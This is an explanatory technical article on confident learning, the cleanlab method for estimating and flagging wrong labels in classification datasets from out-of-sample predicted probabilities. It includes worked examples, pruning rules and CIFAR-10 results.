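# Confident learning: estimating label errors from out-of-sample predicted probabilities

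## What problem does confident learning solve?

Confident learning is a method for finding wrong labels in a dataset. It works on classification data, where each example, such as a photograph or a product review, has a label assigning it to one of a fixed set of classes. Models learn from these labels and researchers test models against them, so wrong labels can harm both training and testing. In *Confident Learning*, Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019) set out the method in its general form and released it as cleanlab, a free software package. The method is best known for finding errors in ten standard test sets.

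An example's given label, usually written ỹ, is the label recorded in the dataset, whether or not it is correct. Its true label, y*, is the correct one. Most given labels are correct, but the dataset doesn't show which ones. The definition of a true label assumes that every example has exactly one correct label, and some real data doesn't clearly fit that assumption. *Label Errors and Confident Learning*, a set of MIT CSAIL lecture notes on the method, shows photographs from the ImageNet collection that contain several objects, and describes bathtubs labelled "tub". People can disagree about whether such labels are errors.

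Confident learning estimates how many labels in a dataset are wrong and which ones they are. A method can get the number right and still flag many correct labels. Suppose 80 of 1,000 labels are wrong, and a method flags 80 examples, of which 40 are mislabelled. Precision and recall are two standard measures of how accurate the flagged list is. Precision is the share of flagged labels that are wrong, here 40 of 80, or 50%. Recall is the share of wrong labels that the method flags, also 50% here. If the method instead flags 200 examples and catches 70 of the errors, recall rises to 87.5% and precision falls to 35%.

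### The joint distribution

Confident learning estimates how many labels are wrong by estimating the joint distribution of given and true labels. This is a table with a cell for each combination of given and true label, and each cell holds the share of all examples with that combination. Here is an invented example for 1,000 photographs of leopards and jaguars.

| | True label: leopard | True label: jaguar | Total |
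|---|---|---|---|
| **Given label: leopard** | 0.54 | 0.02 | 0.56 |
| **Given label: jaguar** | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| **Total** | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.00 |

The two cells where the given and true labels differ add up to 0.08, so 8% of the labels are wrong. These are 60 leopards labelled "jaguar" and 20 jaguars labelled "leopard". The column totals are the true class shares, so leopards make up 60% of the photographs, although counting the given labels would give 56%.

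Dividing each cell by its column total gives the noise transition matrix, which contains the probability that an example of each true class receives each given label. A leopard is labelled "jaguar" with probability 0.06 / 0.60, or 10%, and a jaguar is labelled "leopard" with probability 0.02 / 0.40, or 5%. Someone using the data is more likely to want to know how many of the photographs labelled "jaguar" show leopards. Dividing by the row total gives that figure, which is 0.06 / 0.44, or about 14%. The transition matrix alone is not enough to calculate it or the overall error rate, because both depend on how common each animal is.

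The dataset alone gives only the row totals, 0.56 and 0.44. Infinitely many tables have those totals, including one with no errors. Choosing among them requires an assumption about how the errors arose and more evidence about each photograph.

### Noise that depends only on the class

The assumption goes back to Angluin and Laird's *Learning From Noisy Examples* (1988). They imagined a source that draws an example, determines its correct label, and then reports the opposite label with a fixed probability. Their running example was a customs official learning to recognise smugglers from past searches, some of which missed contraband or wrongly implicated an innocent traveller. They had two classes with the same error rate. That rate had to be below one half, because at one half the labels carry no information.

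Later researchers gave each class its own rates, which makes the noise class-conditional: the chance of a wrong label depends on the true class and on nothing else about the example. In symbols,

p(ỹ = i | y* = j, x) = p(ỹ = i | y* = j),

where x is the example and i and j are classes. Rates do differ between classes in practice. Frénay and Verleysen (2014), in *Classification in the Presence of Label Noise*, a survey of the field, describe medical studies in which the best test, a biopsy say, is too invasive to use on the healthy comparison group. A poorer test labels that group, and more of its labels come out wrong.

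Northcutt and colleagues defend the assumption by pointing out that a leopard is more likely to be mislabelled "jaguar" than "bathtub". That is a good argument for using a separate error rate for each pair of classes. It is weaker support for the claim that the error rate depends only on the class, because a leopard half hidden in a tree at dusk is surely easier to mislabel than one in full sun.

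With instance-dependent noise, the chance of a mistake also depends on the individual example. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (Zhu, Zhang and Ren, 2026) gives the example of a blurry X-ray, which is more likely to be mislabeled than a clear one. A table of class-to-class error rates then holds only averages, and two leopard images can have quite different chances of being labeled as jaguars.

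The kind of label noise in a dataset depends a good deal on how its labels were made. Many labels come from people. Frénay and Verleysen note that people click the wrong button and disagree with one another, and that some are non-experts hired cheaply through crowdsourcing sites. Other labels come from automatic rules. According to Zhu and colleagues, large medical collections often take their labels from software that scans written health records. In WebVision, a set of photographs from the web, each picture's label is the search query that found it.

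Labels can also come from a weaker model. In weak-to-strong supervision, researchers train a more capable model on such labels as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems that outperform them. The weaker model tends to fail on particular kinds of input, so the errors in its labels (weak labels) are closer to the instance-dependent case.

### Predictions from a model that has not seen the label

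The further evidence comes from an auditing model, a classifier whose predicted probabilities confident learning compares with the given labels. Training this model on the dataset and then running it on the same examples works badly, because a flexible model can memorise the labels. If it has memorised that a certain leopard is labelled "jaguar", it will predict "jaguar" with high probability, and the comparison won't reveal the error.

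Forman (2005), in *Counting Positives Accurately Despite Inaccurate Classification*, encountered the same problem in a different task. A classifier's scores on its own training data make the classes look further apart than they are on new data. An experiment by Northcutt and colleagues gives some indirect evidence about wrong labels in particular. They trained a simple classifier on a million Amazon reviews, of which they estimated that 24% had wrong star ratings. Accuracy on separate test reviews fell from 86.3% after 20 passes through the data to 84.4% after 50, which they attributed to the model starting to fit the noise.

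K-fold cross-validation gives each example a predicted probability for every class from a model that wasn't trained on that example. These are called out-of-sample predicted probabilities. The method splits the examples into k equal parts, trains a model on all but one part, and uses it to predict the part left out, repeating until each part has been left out once. With 1,000 photographs and k = 4, each of the four models trains on 750 photographs and predicts the other 250. Northcutt and colleagues mostly used four parts, and Forman used fifty.

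Cross-validation requires training k models, each on only part of the data. Using a model already trained on another dataset avoids this work, provided it wasn't trained on the labels being checked. Northcutt and colleagues used such a model to check WebVision, which has over a million images, in three minutes on a laptop.

A cross-validated auditing model learns from the noisy labels of other examples, so it predicts an example's given label rather than its true one. These predictions can still help identify label errors, as *Learning with Confident Examples* (Northcutt, Wu and Chuang, 2017) showed for two classes. In the table above, suppose that the two animals never look alike and that the model has learned the noise exactly. It gives "jaguar" a probability of 0.10 for any leopard, because one leopard in ten gets that label, and 0.95 for any jaguar. The 60 leopards labelled "jaguar" are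 therefore easy to separate from the real jaguars. A real model's probabilities would be less accurate, but the gap is wide enough to tolerate a good deal of error.

Cross-validation does not help with label errors that follow a pattern. In *Identifying Mislabeled Training Data* (2011, first published in 1999), Brodley and Friedl warned that when a single process has labelled all the data, the held-out data contains the same systematic mistakes as the training data. High accuracy on the held-out data may mean only that the model has learned those mistakes. This problem arises when a weak model labels a whole dataset.

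### Pruning, counting and ranking

Northcutt and colleagues present confident learning as combining older ideas. One is pruning, which means removing suspect examples before training instead of correcting their labels or changing the training procedure to tolerate them. Brodley and Friedl had already built filters that did this. They ran several learning algorithms through cross-validation, and each algorithm tagged an example as mislabelled if its prediction differed from the given label. A majority filter removed an example when more than half of the algorithms tagged it, and a consensus filter only when all of them did. On five datasets, filtering improved the accuracy of the final classifier at noise levels up to 30%. The consensus filter discarded fewer correctly labelled examples than the majority filter but kept more mislabelled ones.

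A filter like this doesn't independently estimate how many labels are wrong. It removes every example whose label differs from the models' predictions, and a model that is overconfident about one class will predict that class too often for examples with other labels.

Counting addresses this, and here the ancestor is Forman, who wanted to know how many items in a collection belonged to a class (news stories about terrorism in a given month, say) without caring which. A mediocre classifier can still support a good count if its error rates are known. Let TPR be the share of real positives that it marks positive, and FPR the share of negatives that it wrongly marks positive. Then

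actual positives = (observed count − FPR × total) / (TPR − FPR).

Suppose a classifier with a true positive rate of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.1 marks 170 of 1,000 stories as positive. The corrected count is (170 − 0.1 × 1,000) / (0.8 − 0.1) = 100, so the raw count is far too high. Cross-validation on the training data can estimate the two rates, but only if the training labels are correct.

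Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, partly relaxed that requirement by allowing labels to be missing, though every label present still had to be right. In a protein database, for example, some members of a class have a label and everything else has none. To estimate what share of the members had been labelled, they trained a model to predict which examples carry a label, then averaged its predicted probability over held-out labelled examples. In one artificial test, the average over only 20 labelled examples was 0.1928, and the true share was 0.2. Confident learning uses averages of this kind as its per-class thresholds.

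After estimating the number of label errors in a class, confident learning sorts the class's examples by the predicted probability of their given label and removes that many with the lowest probabilities. Only the order matters at this step, so it doesn't matter if the model's probabilities are all somewhat too high or too low.

In 2017 Northcutt and colleagues combined noise-rate estimation and ranking in a method for two classes called rank pruning. The method sets two thresholds from average predicted probabilities and estimates the two noise rates by counting the examples beyond them. It uses those rates to estimate how many labels are wrong in each class, then ranks the examples to pick out the wrong labels. The probabilities came from three-fold cross-validation.

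The experimenters trained classifiers to tell each digit in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, from all the others. They first mislabelled half of the digit's examples and gave its label to enough other digits that half of the examples with that label were wrong. A neural network trained after pruning had an error of 0.46% across the digits, but the noise estimates were less accurate. With a simpler classifier, and in settings where up to 90% of a digit's examples were mislabelled, the estimate of that share was off by 10.5 percentage points on average, which is a lot if the true rate is a few per cent. The experimenters flipped the labels at random within each class, so the class-conditional assumption held by construction.

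If a dataset has only two classes, a mislabeled example must belong to the other one. With a thousand classes, it is useful to know which class each mislabeled example belongs to, so the 2019 method estimates the whole joint distribution of given and true labels, where its predecessor estimated two error rates. The method needs no examples with labels known to be correct, only the given labels and a table of out-of-sample predicted probabilities with a row for each example and a column for each class.

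MIT CSAIL gives a simplified example with 100 pictures of dogs, foxes and cows. If the estimated joint probability of the given label "dog" and the true label "fox" is 0.10, about ten of the pictures show foxes but are labelled "dog". The method then flags the ten "dog" pictures with the highest predicted probability of being a fox.

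## How does it count the wrong labels?

Confident learning estimates the joint distribution by guessing the true labels of as many examples as it can, counting the guesses, and scaling up the counts to cover the whole dataset. Northcutt and colleagues give the calculation as three formulas, which can be worked out by hand for two classes and ten examples.

Suppose a dataset has ten examples and two classes, A and B. Six examples have the given label A, and their out-of-sample predicted probabilities of A are 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2. The other four have the given label B, and their probabilities of B are 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1. The probability of the other class is one minus each figure. The A label with 0.2 and the B label with 0.1 look wrong. The two examples with 0.6 are harder to judge.

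### Setting a threshold for each class

An example's self-confidence is the predicted probability of its own given label. The class threshold, t, is the average self-confidence of all the examples given that class. For class j,

t_j = (sum of p_j(x) over all examples x with given label j) / n_j,

where p_j(x) is the predicted probability that x belongs to class j, and n_j is the number of examples labelled j. Here the thresholds are

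t_A = (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.8 + 0.6 + 0.2) / 6 = 0.70

t_B = (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.6 + 0.1) / 4 = 0.60.

The threshold t_j is the average predicted probability of class j among examples labeled j. If an example's predicted probability of class j is at least t_j, confident learning treats that as good evidence that its true label is j, whatever its given label is.

The cut-off for each class is an average partly because models are often more confident about some classes than others. A single cut-off of 0.8 would include nearly every example from a class the model predicts with high confidence, and hardly any from a class it predicts with low confidence. An average adjusts to the model's confidence in each class.

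An average also tends to fall between the probabilities of correctly labelled examples and those of wrongly labelled ones. In the leopard and jaguar example, the photographs labelled "jaguar" had jaguar probabilities of 0.95 for the 380 jaguars and 0.10 for the 60 leopards, which average 0.83. Every jaguar is above that threshold and every leopard is below it, and setting it didn't require knowing how many there were of each. *Intelligence, physics and information* (2020) makes the same argument for rank pruning, the two-class forerunner of confident learning, whose thresholds separate the two true classes perfectly when the probabilities are ideal.

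Wrong labels lower the average, so a class with many of them has a lower threshold. Without the example at 0.2, t_A would be 0.80 instead of 0.70. Northcutt and colleagues mention that a stricter threshold, such as the 90th percentile of self-confidence, could find errors with more certainty. They kept the mean because their proofs use it, and left the alternatives for later work.

### Filling in the confident joint

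The confident joint, C, is a table of counts with a row for each given label and a column for each guessed true label:

C[i][j] = the number of examples with given label i that pass the threshold for class j.

Each example can go into only one cell. This is how the ten examples come out:

| Given label | p(A) | p(B) | Threshold passed | Counted as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | A | A |
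| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | A | A |
| A | 0.8 | 0.2 | A | A |
| A | 0.8 | 0.2 | A | A |
| A | 0.6 | 0.4 | none | not counted |
| A | 0.2 | 0.8 | B | B |
| B | 0.1 | 0.9 | B | B |
| B | 0.2 | 0.8 | B | B |
| B | 0.4 | 0.6 | B | B |
| B | 0.9 | 0.1 | A | A |

The row for given label A is therefore [4, 1], and the row for given label B is [1, 3]. The diagonal cells, 4 and 3, count the labels the method classes as correct. The other two cells count suspected errors, with one example labeled A that may really be B and one labeled B that may really be A.

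Northcutt and colleagues call it a collision when an example passes more than one threshold. This can't happen with classes A and B, because an example would need a p(A) of at least 0.70 and a p(B) of at least 0.60, and the two must add up to 1. Collisions happen more easily with more classes. If the thresholds for dog, fox and cow are 0.40, 0.35 and 0.80, a picture with probabilities of 0.45, 0.40 and 0.15 passes for both dog and fox. The method counts it once, as a dog, because dog has the higher probability.

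The paper is slightly inconsistent about this rule. Its formula chooses the most probable class among those whose thresholds the example passes. Its pseudocode chooses the most probable class overall, as does the source code of the Cleanlab package. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) also describes the second version.

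The formula and the code can count the same picture differently. Suppose the thresholds are 0.60 for cow and 0.25 for both dog and fox, and the model gives a picture probabilities of 0.40 for cow, 0.32 for dog and 0.28 for fox. The picture meets the thresholds for both dog and fox, which is a collision. The formula counts it as a dog, the more probable of those two classes. The code counts it as a cow, the most probable class overall, even though 0.40 is below the cow threshold. This disagreement requires a model that spreads its probability over several classes, and collisions become rarer as the model puts more of its probability on one class.

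### From counts to a joint distribution

The counts for given label A add up to 5, but six examples have that label. Confident learning corrects this by rescaling each row to the known number of examples with that label:

rescaled C[i][j] = C[i][j] × n_i / (sum of row i of C).

The first row becomes 4 × 6/5 = 4.8 and 1 × 6/5 = 1.2. The second row already adds up to 4, so it stays at 1 and 3. The formula never divides by zero, because at least one example in each class must reach that class's average.

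The last step is to divide every cell by the total number of examples, here ten, so that the table adds up to 1. This gives the estimated joint distribution, Q:

| | True label: A | True label: B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Given label: A** | 0.48 | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| **Given label: B** | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| **Total** | 0.58 | 0.42 | 1.00 |

The other estimates follow from this table in the same way as for the leopards and jaguars:

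- The error rate is 0.12 + 0.10 = 0.22, or 22%.
- The true class shares are 58% for A and 42% for B. The given labels put them at 60% and 40%.
- In the noise transition matrix, a true A gets the label B with probability 0.10 / 0.58, or 17%, and a true B gets the label A with probability 0.12 / 0.42, or 29%.
- The share of wrong labels is 0.12 / 0.60, or 20%, among the A labels and 0.10 / 0.40, or 25%, among the B labels.

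Cleanlab gives a slightly different answer for the same ten examples because its code rounds the rescaled counts to whole examples while keeping the row totals fixed. The counts 4.8 and 1.2 become 5 and 1, and the error rate comes out at 20%. The rounding should matter much less in a larger dataset.

A count depends only on whether a probability is above or below a threshold, but the threshold is an average, so the exact probabilities affect where it falls. Northcutt and colleagues are therefore nearly right when they say that the counts depend only on how the probabilities rank, and that this makes the method robust when the probabilities are inaccurate. Suppose the model had given the first B example a probability of 0.95 instead of 0.90. The order of the examples stays the same, but t_B rises from 0.60 to 0.61, so the example at 0.6 no longer passes. The second row of counts becomes [1,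 2], which rescales to [1.33, 2.67], and the estimated error rate rises from 22% to 25%.

The change is so large because there are only ten examples and one of them was exactly on the threshold. With thousands of examples, one crossing the threshold would hardly matter. Cleanlab lowers each threshold by a millionth for the comparison, so that a rounding error doesn't exclude an example exactly on it.

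### Examples that pass no threshold

The uncounted example is labelled A and has a p(A) of 0.6. The model gives A a higher probability than B, but 0.6 is below the average p(A) for examples labelled A. With these thresholds, any example with a p(A) between 0.4 and 0.7 goes uncounted.

Some uncounted examples don't belong in the dataset. A photograph of a teapot in a collection of dogs, foxes and cows might get a probability of about a third for each animal, and it wouldn't be counted if all three thresholds were higher than that. Northcutt and colleagues see this as an advantage, since such pictures don't distort the counts. A comment in Cleanlab's code says that uncounted examples are often outliers. But correctly labelled examples can go uncounted too. If self-confidence in a class were spread evenly around its average, about half of the class would fall below the threshold. In practice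 a good classifier gives most examples a probability near 1, and the few much lower values pull the average down, so most of the class passes.

Rescaling then adds the uncounted examples back into the estimate, assuming they have the same error rate as the counted examples with the same given label. In the calculation above, one in five of the counted A's was wrong, so the uncounted A adds 0.8 to the correct labels and 0.2 to the wrong ones. If the other nine guesses are right, the real error rate is 20% if the uncounted A is labeled correctly and 30% if it isn't.

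MIT's *Label Errors* (2024), a set of lecture slides, includes an example where rescaling goes wrong. The slides count eight pictures of cows, foxes and dogs, using thresholds of 0.7, 0.7 and 0.9. Seven pictures pass a threshold, and two of them are counted as suspected errors. The eighth is labelled "dog" but has a dog probability of only 0.5, and the slides mark it "out of distribution". The only other picture labelled "dog" is counted as correct. Rescaling would turn that one correct dog into two, so the estimate would treat a picture that may not show a dog at all as correctly labelled.

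For rank pruning, *Intelligence, physics and information* justifies counting only the confident examples by assuming that mislabelling is uniformly random within each class, so the confident examples have the same noise rates as the rest. This assumption fails if the pictures that confuse the model also confuse the people labelling them. The uncounted examples will then have higher noise rates than the counted ones, and the estimate will be too low.

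Even with class-conditional noise, rescaling by rows can introduce its own error if one class is harder to recognise than the other. Suppose that in a dataset of 1,000 examples, every true A passes the right threshold, but half of the true B's pass no threshold.

| Given label | True label | Actual number | Counted | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 540 | 540 | 568 |
| A | B | 60 | 30 | 32 |
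| B | A | 40 | 40 | 73 |
| B | B | 360 | 180 | 327 |

The estimated error rate is 10.4%, close to the true 10%, because the method overcounts A's labelled B and undercounts B's labelled A by nearly the same amount. Most of the actual errors are B's labelled A, but the rescaled table has more than twice as many A's labelled B as B's labelled A. The estimates also reverse which class has the higher noise rate. True B's are labelled A 14.3% of the time and true A's are labelled B 6.9% of the time, but the estimates are 8.8% and 11.3% respectively.

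Rank pruning calculated its noise rates by dividing the unscaled counts by the number of confident examples in each true class. That would give 30/210 = 14.3% and 40/580 = 6.9%, both correct. Rescaling makes the table match the known number of examples with each given label, but it can put the errors in the wrong cells. The overall error rate may therefore be more reliable than the estimate for any one pair of classes.

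### Comparison with a plain confusion matrix

A simpler method is to skip the thresholds and take the model's top prediction as the true label. Counting examples by given label and top prediction produces a confusion matrix. For the ten examples above, its rows are [5, 1] and [1, 3], which gives an error rate of 20%. The only difference from the confident joint is that the example it left out now counts as a correctly labeled A.

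The simpler method fails when the model is overconfident about one class. Take another ten examples, five labelled A and five labelled B, with one wrong label in each group. A model that had learned the noise exactly would give every true A a p(A) of 0.80 and every true B a p(A) of 0.20. Suppose the actual model overestimates p(A), giving 0.95 for every true A and 0.60 for every true B.

The top prediction is now A for all ten examples. The confusion matrix has the rows [5, 0] and [5, 0], so it counts no true B's and gives an error rate of 50%, when the true rate is 20%. It counts all five B labels as wrong, including the four correct ones, and misses the B mislabeled as A.

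The class thresholds adjust to the model's bias:

t_A = (4 × 0.95 + 0.60) / 5 = 0.88

t_B = (4 × 0.40 + 0.05) / 5 = 0.33.

A true B has a p(B) of only 0.40, but that is above the 0.33 threshold for B, and its p(A) of 0.60 is below the 0.88 threshold for A. So every true B counts as B, and every true A counts as A. The confident joint has rows [4, 1] and [1, 4], which gives the correct error rate of 20%.

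This works because the bias affects the thresholds in the same way as the probabilities. If a model's scores for a class are all twice as high, or all higher by the same amount, the average changes to match and the same examples pass. MIT's *Advanced Confident Learning* (2024), another set of slides from the same course, adds that the method also works on logits, the raw scores that a neural network produces before it converts them to probabilities. The counts may differ, though, because the conversion does more than stretch or shift each class's scores. Thresholds also don't correct for bias in a collision, because the method then compares the probabilities of different classes directly, which favors a class that the model is overconfident about.

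Northcutt and colleagues compared the confident joint with the confusion matrix on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, after switching labels at random according to a known table. With 20% or 40% of the labels wrong, the typical error in a cell of the estimated joint distribution was 0.004 for the confident joint and 0.006 for the confusion matrix. For comparison, the 90 cells for wrong labels average only about 0.004 each at 40% noise. With 70% wrong, both methods did worse and the difference nearly disappeared. The gains are modest, but CIFAR-10 has equal numbers of each class, which makes it a fairly easy case for the confusion matrix.

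The gap was wider on two datasets with their original labels, and it went in opposite directions. In ImageNet, the confident joint counted 645 photographs labelled "projectile" as missiles, and the confusion matrix counted 494. On a sample of a million Amazon reviews, the confusion matrix marked about 291,000 ratings as wrong and the confident joint about 246,000. Five-star ratings made up 79% of the full collection, an imbalance that the thresholds should help with. But it's hard to tell which number is closer to the truth, because the researchers had built the sample around 244,000 reviews that versions of confident learning had already flagged.

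Cleanlab's default count of label errors loses some of the benefit of the thresholds. Cleanlab starts with the suspected errors in the confident joint, then drops any whose given label is also the model's top prediction. In the overconfident example, this removes the B labelled A, so Cleanlab would report one error instead of two. The default also doesn't rescale the counts. The documentation warns that it may be too low for data with few classes, and suggests the rescaled count for datasets with fewer than four classes.

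### What the method needs and what it costs

The calculation doesn't require known true labels or a record of who labelled each example. Some other methods compare several people's labels for the same example, but MIT's *Label Errors* notes that confident learning assumes one label per example. It also doesn't need the auditing model's weights, gradients or training procedure, so it works with any classifier that gives a score for each class.

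For n examples and m classes, the number of steps and the storage grow in proportion to nm + m². The first term is the size of the table of probabilities, which the method reads once to calculate the thresholds and once to compare each probability with them. The second is the size of the confident joint. For a million images in 1,000 classes, the table holds a billion probabilities and the confident joint has a million cells. Northcutt and colleagues report that finding the label errors in ImageNet took three minutes on an ordinary desktop processor.

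Producing the probabilities takes far longer than using them to find the errors. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, cross-validation took an hour and finding the errors took less than a minute. Confident learning took under three hours in total, including an hour of retraining on the cleaned data. INCV, an earlier method that repeats cross-validation and the plain top-prediction count over several rounds, took between 6 and 20 hours on the same machine, including training.

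A single model trained on all the data would avoid the extra training, but the counts could become useless. In *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers on human labels, about 40% of which were wrong, until the models reproduced at least 99% of the wrong labels. Checking for labels that differed from the model's prediction then found no more than 1% of the errors. Their own method looks for wrong labels using the model's gradients, the changes that each example would make to the model's weights. It needs access to the inside of the model but no further training. They estimate that confident learning, which trained four more models in their tests, takes about 100 times as much computation.

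It takes less compute than cross-validation to train one model and record its predictions throughout training, including the early stages before it has memorised the wrong labels. Pickler, Kamassury and Silva (2025), in *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods*, found that this worked better than cross-validation for most methods other than confident learning. However, they set the share of examples each method flagged using the dataset's true noise rate, which someone with a new dataset would have to estimate.

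The k models trained in cross-validation may differ in confidence, so it would be more accurate to calculate separate thresholds for the examples each model predicts. Cleanlab, which uses five parts by default, instead pools all the predictions and calculates one set of thresholds. According to its documentation, separate calculations on a dataset of 100 examples would use only 20 examples each, too few for a reliable count.

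## How does it choose which labels to flag, and what did removing them gain?

The estimated joint distribution might show that 30 of the pictures labelled "dog" are foxes, but not which ones. Northcutt and colleagues tested five rules for choosing which labels to flag. Some rank the labels from most to least suspicious, which can be done in two common ways.

### Ranking the labels

The simpler ranking puts the labels with the lowest self-confidence first. Normalized margin also takes the alternatives into account:

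normalized margin = p(given label) − highest p(any other class).

The margin is close to −1 when the model is nearly certain of a different class, and close to 1 when it is nearly certain of the given label. Ranking by margin and ranking by self-confidence give the same order when there are two classes, because the margin is then twice the self-confidence minus one, but the orders can differ with three or more.

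Take ten pictures labelled "dog" in a dataset of dogs, foxes and cows. Four of them have a dog probability of 0.95. The other six are less clear:

| Picture | p(dog), the self-confidence | p(fox) | p(cow) | Normalized margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.05 | −0.75 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.05 | −0.55 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.80 | −0.65 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.34 | −0.06 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.00 | −0.20 |
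| 6 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.15 |

Both rankings start with pictures 1, 3 and 2, in that order. Self-confidence then ranks picture 4 ahead of picture 5, and normalized margin does the opposite. Picture 5 has one clear alternative and may well be a fox. Picture 4 has nearly equal probabilities for all three animals, so it could be blurred or show some other animal, such as a goat.

Cleanlab recommends normalized margin for finding mislabeled examples that belong to another class in the dataset, and self-confidence for finding examples that fit none of the classes or several of them. Its scoring function uses self-confidence by default. Northcutt and colleagues found that normalized margin worked well for sorting label errors after one of the rules had flagged them.

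In *Model-Agnostic Label Quality Scoring to Detect Real-World Label Errors* (2022), Kuan and Mueller of Cleanlab compared the rankings on five image datasets with known true labels. They divided the share of wrong labels among the 100 most suspicious examples by the share in the whole dataset. With their most accurate model, this ratio was 5.0 for self-confidence and 4.5 for normalized margin on a set of food photographs, and 5.8 and 4.3 on a set of Roman numerals with various kinds of problem. The rankings tied exactly on three versions of CIFAR-10, probably because nearly all of the top 100 labels were wrong under either ranking. The choice of ranking seems to matter most when a dataset contains pictures that don't belong in any class.

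### Five rules for flagging

The five rules are:

- Top prediction: flag every example whose given label differs from the model's most probable class. This is the plain confusion-matrix method.
- Off-diagonal counts: flag every example that the confident joint counted under a different class from its given label.
- Prune by class: for each given label, take the estimated number of errors from the rescaled table, and flag that many examples with the lowest self-confidence.
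- Prune by noise rate: do this separately for each pair of classes. If the table has three foxes labelled "dog", flag the three "dog" pictures where p(fox) − p(dog) is largest.
- Both together: flag only the examples that prune by class and prune by noise rate both select.

For the ten pictures above, the dog threshold is the average dog probability, 0.54. Suppose the fox and cow thresholds are both 0.70. Pictures 1 and 2 then count as foxes, picture 3 as a cow and the four clear pictures as dogs. Pictures 4, 5 and 6 don't reach any threshold, so they are not counted. Scaling the seven counted pictures up to ten gives 5.7 dogs, 2.9 foxes and 1.4 cows, or 6, 3 and 1 after rounding. The method therefore estimates that four of the ten labels are wrong.

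| Rule | Pictures flagged | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Top prediction | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | Fox or cow is the most probable class |
| Off-diagonal counts | 1, 2, 3 | They pass the fox or cow threshold |
| Prune by class | 1, 2, 3, 4 | The four lowest self-confidences |
| Prune by noise rate | 1, 2, 3, 5 | The three largest fox-minus-dog gaps, and the largest cow-minus-dog gap |
| Both together | 1, 2, 3 | Both pruning rules select them |

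Every rule flags the three obvious cases, and the differences are all about pictures 4 and 5.

Both pruning rules depend on the rescaled table, so errors in the table affect which labels they flag. In the earlier dataset of 1,000 examples, where half of the true B's passed no threshold, rescaling estimated that 73 B labels and 32 A labels were wrong, but the actual numbers were 40 and 60. The pruning rules would flag 73 B labels, at least 33 of them correct, and miss at least 28 of the wrong A labels. The off-diagonal rule would flag only the 70 errors that the method had counted directly, so it would miss 30 errors but flag no correct labels.

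Northcutt and colleagues made off-diagonal counts their default rule, partly because it exactly matches the conditions of their main proof. The Cleanlab package prunes by noise rate by default, according to its *filter* documentation, so users who keep the standard settings aren't using the rule that the proof covers. A comment in Cleanlab's source code raises the question of switching the default to off-diagonal counts.

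The package also has two options that the 2019 method lacked, which rank the whole dataset by self-confidence or normalized margin and flag the labels with the lowest scores, up to the estimated number of errors. With the other rules, the package unflags labels that match the model's top prediction, and its default count also excludes them.

Cleanlab, a company Northcutt founded with Anish Athalye and Jonas Mueller, has maintained the package. Northcutt (2026), in *Letter from the CEO*, announced on 28 January that Handshake had acquired the company and that the package would remain open source, under the more permissive Apache-2.0 licence. Handshake runs a career network and recruits people from it to produce training data for AI developers. Cleanlab's GitHub account still hosted the code in July 2026. In November, the main Python package index still listed version 2.9.0 as the current release.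 piwheels' *cleanlab* listing dates that version to 13 January, two weeks before the announcement.

### Reweighting the classes after removal

Removing mislabeled examples changes the balance between classes. In the earlier table of 1,000 leopard and jaguar photographs, 60 of the 600 leopards and 20 of the 400 jaguars were mislabeled. Removing all 80 leaves 540 leopards and 380 jaguars, so leopards fall from 60% of the photographs to 58.7%.

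Northcutt and colleagues correct for this by giving each class a weight in training:

weight of class i = (estimated share of examples with true label i) / (estimated share with both given and true label i).

The weight is 0.60 / 0.54 = 1.11 for leopards and 0.40 / 0.38 = 1.05 for jaguars. Multiplying 540 by 1.11 and 380 by 1.05 restores the original 600 and 400. Each weight equals one divided by the probability that a member of the class gets the correct label, so classes that lose a larger share of their examples get larger weights.

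Reweighting compensates for the number of photographs removed from each class, but it doesn't bring back the photographs themselves. That does no harm if the errors were random within each class, because the remaining leopards are then a fair sample of all leopards. But if people mostly mislabelled leopards photographed at dusk, the cleaned data has too few of those, and giving the remaining leopards more weight doesn't correct that.

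### Artificial errors in CIFAR-10

Northcutt and colleagues ran their main experiments on CIFAR-10, treating its 50,000 training images as correctly labelled. They switched 20%, 40% or 70% of the labels using randomly generated tables of error rates. They also varied the sparsity, which is the share of the 90 possible kinds of mistake (labelling one class as another) that never occur. At a sparsity of 0.6, the same number of errors is concentrated in 36 kinds of mistake. MIT's lecture slides describe high sparsity as more realistic. In ImageNet, for example, people might label a missile "projectile" but hardly ever "wool".

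At zero sparsity, four of the rules had the following precision and recall, averaged over ten runs:

| Rule | Precision, 20% noise | Recall, 20% noise | Precision, 40% noise | Recall, 40% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-diagonal counts | 67% | 86% | 78% | 91% |
| Prune by class | 64% | 96% | 76% | 94% |
| Prune by noise rate | 65% | 93% | 82% | 88% |
| Both together | 67% | 93% | 82% | 87% |

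At 20% noise, 10,000 labels were wrong. The off-diagonal rule found about 8,600 of them but flagged about 12,800 labels in total, so removing every flagged label would also have discarded about 4,200 correct ones. Counting every flag as an error would put the error rate at 26%. Precision was higher at 40% noise, partly because even a random selection contains more errors when more labels are wrong.

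At 20% noise, the estimated joint distribution has a typical error of 0.004 per cell. That is small compared with the value of about 0.08 in each cell for correct labels, but larger than the average of 0.0022 across the 90 cells for mistakes.

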